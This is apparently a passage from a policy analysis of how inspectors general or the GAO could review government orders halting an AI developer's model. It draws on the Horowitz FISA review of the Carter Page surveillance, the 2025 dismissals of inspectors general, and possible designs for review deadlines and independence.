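In March 2018 the Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, began reviewing an FBI investigation into whether Donald Trump's 2016 campaign had coordinated with Russia. The FBI had obtained secret court orders to monitor Carter Page, a former campaign adviser, for about 11 months. Investigators examined more than a million documents and interviewed more than 100 people for his office's *Review of Four FISA Applications* (2019). Two witnesses outside the department declined to talk. The findings came out in December 2019, more than two years after the surveillance ended.

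The FBI's first application for an order contained seven significant inaccuracies and omissions, all of which reappeared in every renewal. Horowitz (2019), in *DOJ OIG FISA Report*, told a Senate committee that there were 17 by the third renewal. In January 2017, FBI agents learned of serious reasons to doubt one of their main sources, but they did not tell the Justice Department's lawyers, and all three renewals left this out.

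Four different judges had approved the surveillance of Page after hearing only the government's side. Errors could go unnoticed in the same way under a halt law that lets a judge rule without hearing the developer, or when officials renew a halt by copying an earlier finding. Unlike Page, Alder would at least know about the halt and could correct mistakes in the evidence.

The review was especially good at tracing how information from a political rival influenced the FBI. The main source was Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer working for a research firm hired by lawyers for Hillary Clinton's campaign. In August 2016 government lawyers wanted more evidence before seeking an order against Page. The investigators received Steele's reports on 19 September and asked the lawyers about an order again that day. Horowitz concluded that the reports played a "central and essential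 role" in the decision to seek surveillance. FBI policy allows agents to use a biased source if they assess the information critically, and the Secretary could reasonably treat a file from Birch the same way. An inspector general could establish whether the Secretary's staff had made that assessment.

Horowitz was more cautious about motive. An earlier review had found anti-Trump messages from Peter Strzok, an FBI official who took part in the decision to open the investigation. But Strzok's superior made that decision after days of discussion with colleagues, and Horowitz found no documentary or testimonial evidence that political bias had influenced it. He also found no such evidence of intentional misconduct by the agents who helped prepare the surveillance applications, but received no satisfactory explanation for their errors.

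If an official's explanation was reasonable and consistent with the rules, Horowitz's office would not infer an improper motive without documents or testimony pointing to one. This is fair to officials, but it means that a finding of "no evidence of bias" does not rule out bias. Horowitz's conclusion about the opening of the investigation also remains disputed. John Durham, a special counsel with power to compel testimony, concluded in 2023 that the FBI had lacked adequate grounds for a full investigation. In Alder's case, the flaw is real, so the Secretary would have a reasonable explanation. To find an improper motive, an inspector general would probably need a hostile message from somebody who had clearly influenced the order.

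Horowitz's team discovered that an FBI lawyer had altered an email about Page, and the lawyer pleaded guilty in 2020. The Justice Department conceded that the last two surveillance orders had lacked a sufficient basis. Horowitz also began a wider audit. It found errors, unsupported facts or missing files in all 29 of the other applications it sampled (Setzer, 2020, *Justice Department Inspector General Finds Broader Pattern of Errors in FISA Applications*). The FBI accepted those findings and said that reforms its director had ordered in December would fix the problems (WABE, *Justice Department IG Finds Widespread Problems With FBI’s FISA Applications*). The department later judged very few of the errors in the 29 applications to be serious. Even so, the audit makes it more plausible that carelessness explains some of the errors about Page.

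### How long a review takes

A halt would already have been renewed repeatedly by the time a review as slow as these came out. The table is based on the assumptions that the review starts on the first day of a provisional order and that the Secretary renews the halt at every opportunity.

| Review | Time from start to publication | Stage a halt would have reached |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce warning about tariff exemptions | 12 months | Third renewal |
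| Justice review of FBI surveillance | 20 months | Sixth renewal |
| Commerce audit of tariff exemptions | 27 months | Eighth renewal |

Reviewing a single halt order should be faster, because it would involve far fewer documents, but even small reviews can take many months. In September 2019 the Commerce Department's inspector general began investigating one press statement, in which the department's weather agency had supported President Trump's claim that Hurricane Dorian threatened Alabama. The inspector general published the findings ten months later, after complaining that the department was obstructing their release with vague claims of privilege.

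A late report could still help Alder if the halt continued. An inspector general might find enough evidence of bad faith in officials' emails to persuade a judge to look beyond the agency's record, and Alder could use it to challenge the next renewal. If the halt had lasted only 45 days, the report might embarrass the Secretary, but it would come too late to save Alder's product launch.

### Blocked investigations and dismissals

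The Secretary of Homeland Security, who would issue orders under the AI Kill Switch Act, can stop the department's inspector general from pursuing investigations that need sensitive information about matters such as intelligence, counterterrorism or undercover operations. The Secretary must first decide that this is necessary to protect national security. The power has a good reason, since an investigation could expose a secret source. But a halt prompted by foreign hackers might well depend on such information, so the Secretary could block an investigation of the Secretary's own order. The Secretary would have to give reasons in writing, and the inspector general would have to send them to Congress within 30 days. The Secretary of Commerce has no equivalent power under the Inspector General Act, which is an advantage of the FRONTIER Act.

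A president can also remove the inspector general. On 24 January 2025 President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general, including those at all but two of the cabinet departments that had one. The eight who later sued had each received the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", according to AccessWDUN (2025). The law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons for each removal, and Trump had given neither. The government argued that a president can remove inspectors general without showing cause or waiting 30 days. Ronald Reagan had dismissed all the inspectors general when he took office in 1981, but Congress did not yet require advance notice.

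On 24 September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes called it "obvious" that Trump had broken the law but refused to reinstate the eight fired inspectors general, according to Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* (2025). She reasoned that losing 30 days of work was not irreparable harm, Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) reported. Had she reinstated them, Trump could also have given proper notice and removed them again a month later.

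Reyes put off deciding whether the inspectors were entitled to other remedies until the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the president's power to fire the heads of independent agencies. *President can fire independent agency heads without cause, Supreme Court rules* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that the Court held on 29 June 2026 that no cause is needed. That strengthens the government's position against the inspectors but may not decide their case, because the law they rely on only delays a removal and requires an explanation; it does not limit the president's reasons. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* lists the inspectors' case as ongoing, with a docket last updated in July 2026.

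For Alder, the important point is that a dismissed inspector general may not get the job back even after winning the legal argument. By May 2025 the president had nominated replacements for four of the eight. An inspector general investigating a halt that the president personally wanted would know about this risk.

### Designs that might work better

Congress could require the department's inspector general to review every halt order and report within 30 days. The review could realistically meet that deadline only if it did not assess how dangerous the model is. It could cover who contacted the department about the model, whether officials had tested comparable models, whether the department's specialists objected, and whether the evidence matched the stated reasons. A standing team of ten people at $250,000 each would cost $2.5 million a year. The team would pay for itself if it prevented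 one wrongful halt costing $500 million every 200 years.

Congress has set such deadlines before. In March 2006 it ordered the Justice Department's inspector general to audit the FBI's use of national security letters, which demand customer records without a judge's approval. A year later the inspector general reported serious misuse. This took much longer than 30 days, but the audit covered several years of letters from across the country.

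The inspector general would also need access from the first day. The Secretary could send the order and its evidence as soon as the developer receives them, along with a log of every outside contact about the model. The log would supply the records that were missing in the tariff programme, if officials filled it in honestly. Early access matters because the prospect of a later investigation may not make officials careful. The FBI agents in Page's case told Horowitz that they had expected close scrutiny, and they still made 17 significant errors. The inspector general should observe without advising, because an inspector general who helped make a decision would find it hard to criticise.

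A special inspector general could track a halt order across several agencies. Congress created such offices for Iraq's reconstruction, the 2008 bank bailout, Afghanistan's reconstruction and the 2020 pandemic loans. The Afghanistan office could examine spending by the Defense and State departments together, and one for AI could cover Commerce, Homeland Security and the NSA. But the bailout and pandemic inspectors each took office more than two months after Congress created their jobs, so an inspector for AI halts would have to be in place before a halt, perhaps with little to do for years. The president could also dismiss this inspector, as Trump dismissed the Afghanistan inspector in January 2025.

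The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, is better protected. Its head serves a single 15-year term, and only Congress can remove them. But Congress could not let the GAO cancel a halt, because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an officer whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power. The GAO can work to a deadline, since it must decide disputes over federal contracts within 100 days, but it has often struggled to get information from intelligence agencies.

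| Design | Could it report within 45 days? | Can the president dismiss its head? | Could it investigate other agencies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector general with existing powers | Unlikely | Yes | No |
| Automatic review with first-day access | Yes, if the task is narrow | Yes | No |
| Special inspector general | Yes, if already in place | Yes | Yes, if the law allows it |
| GAO | Possibly, with a new deadline | No | Yes, but with difficulty on intelligence |

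Congress could give the 30-day review to the inspector general and make the GAO the backup. If the president dismissed the inspector general or the Secretary blocked the review, the GAO would take over and have another 30 days to finish. The Secretary could renew the halt only after Congress had the report or the last deadline had passed, so a slow reviewer could not end a justified halt. Removing the inspector general would then gain an administration a few weeks at most, though the GAO might still have trouble getting the intelligence behind the order.
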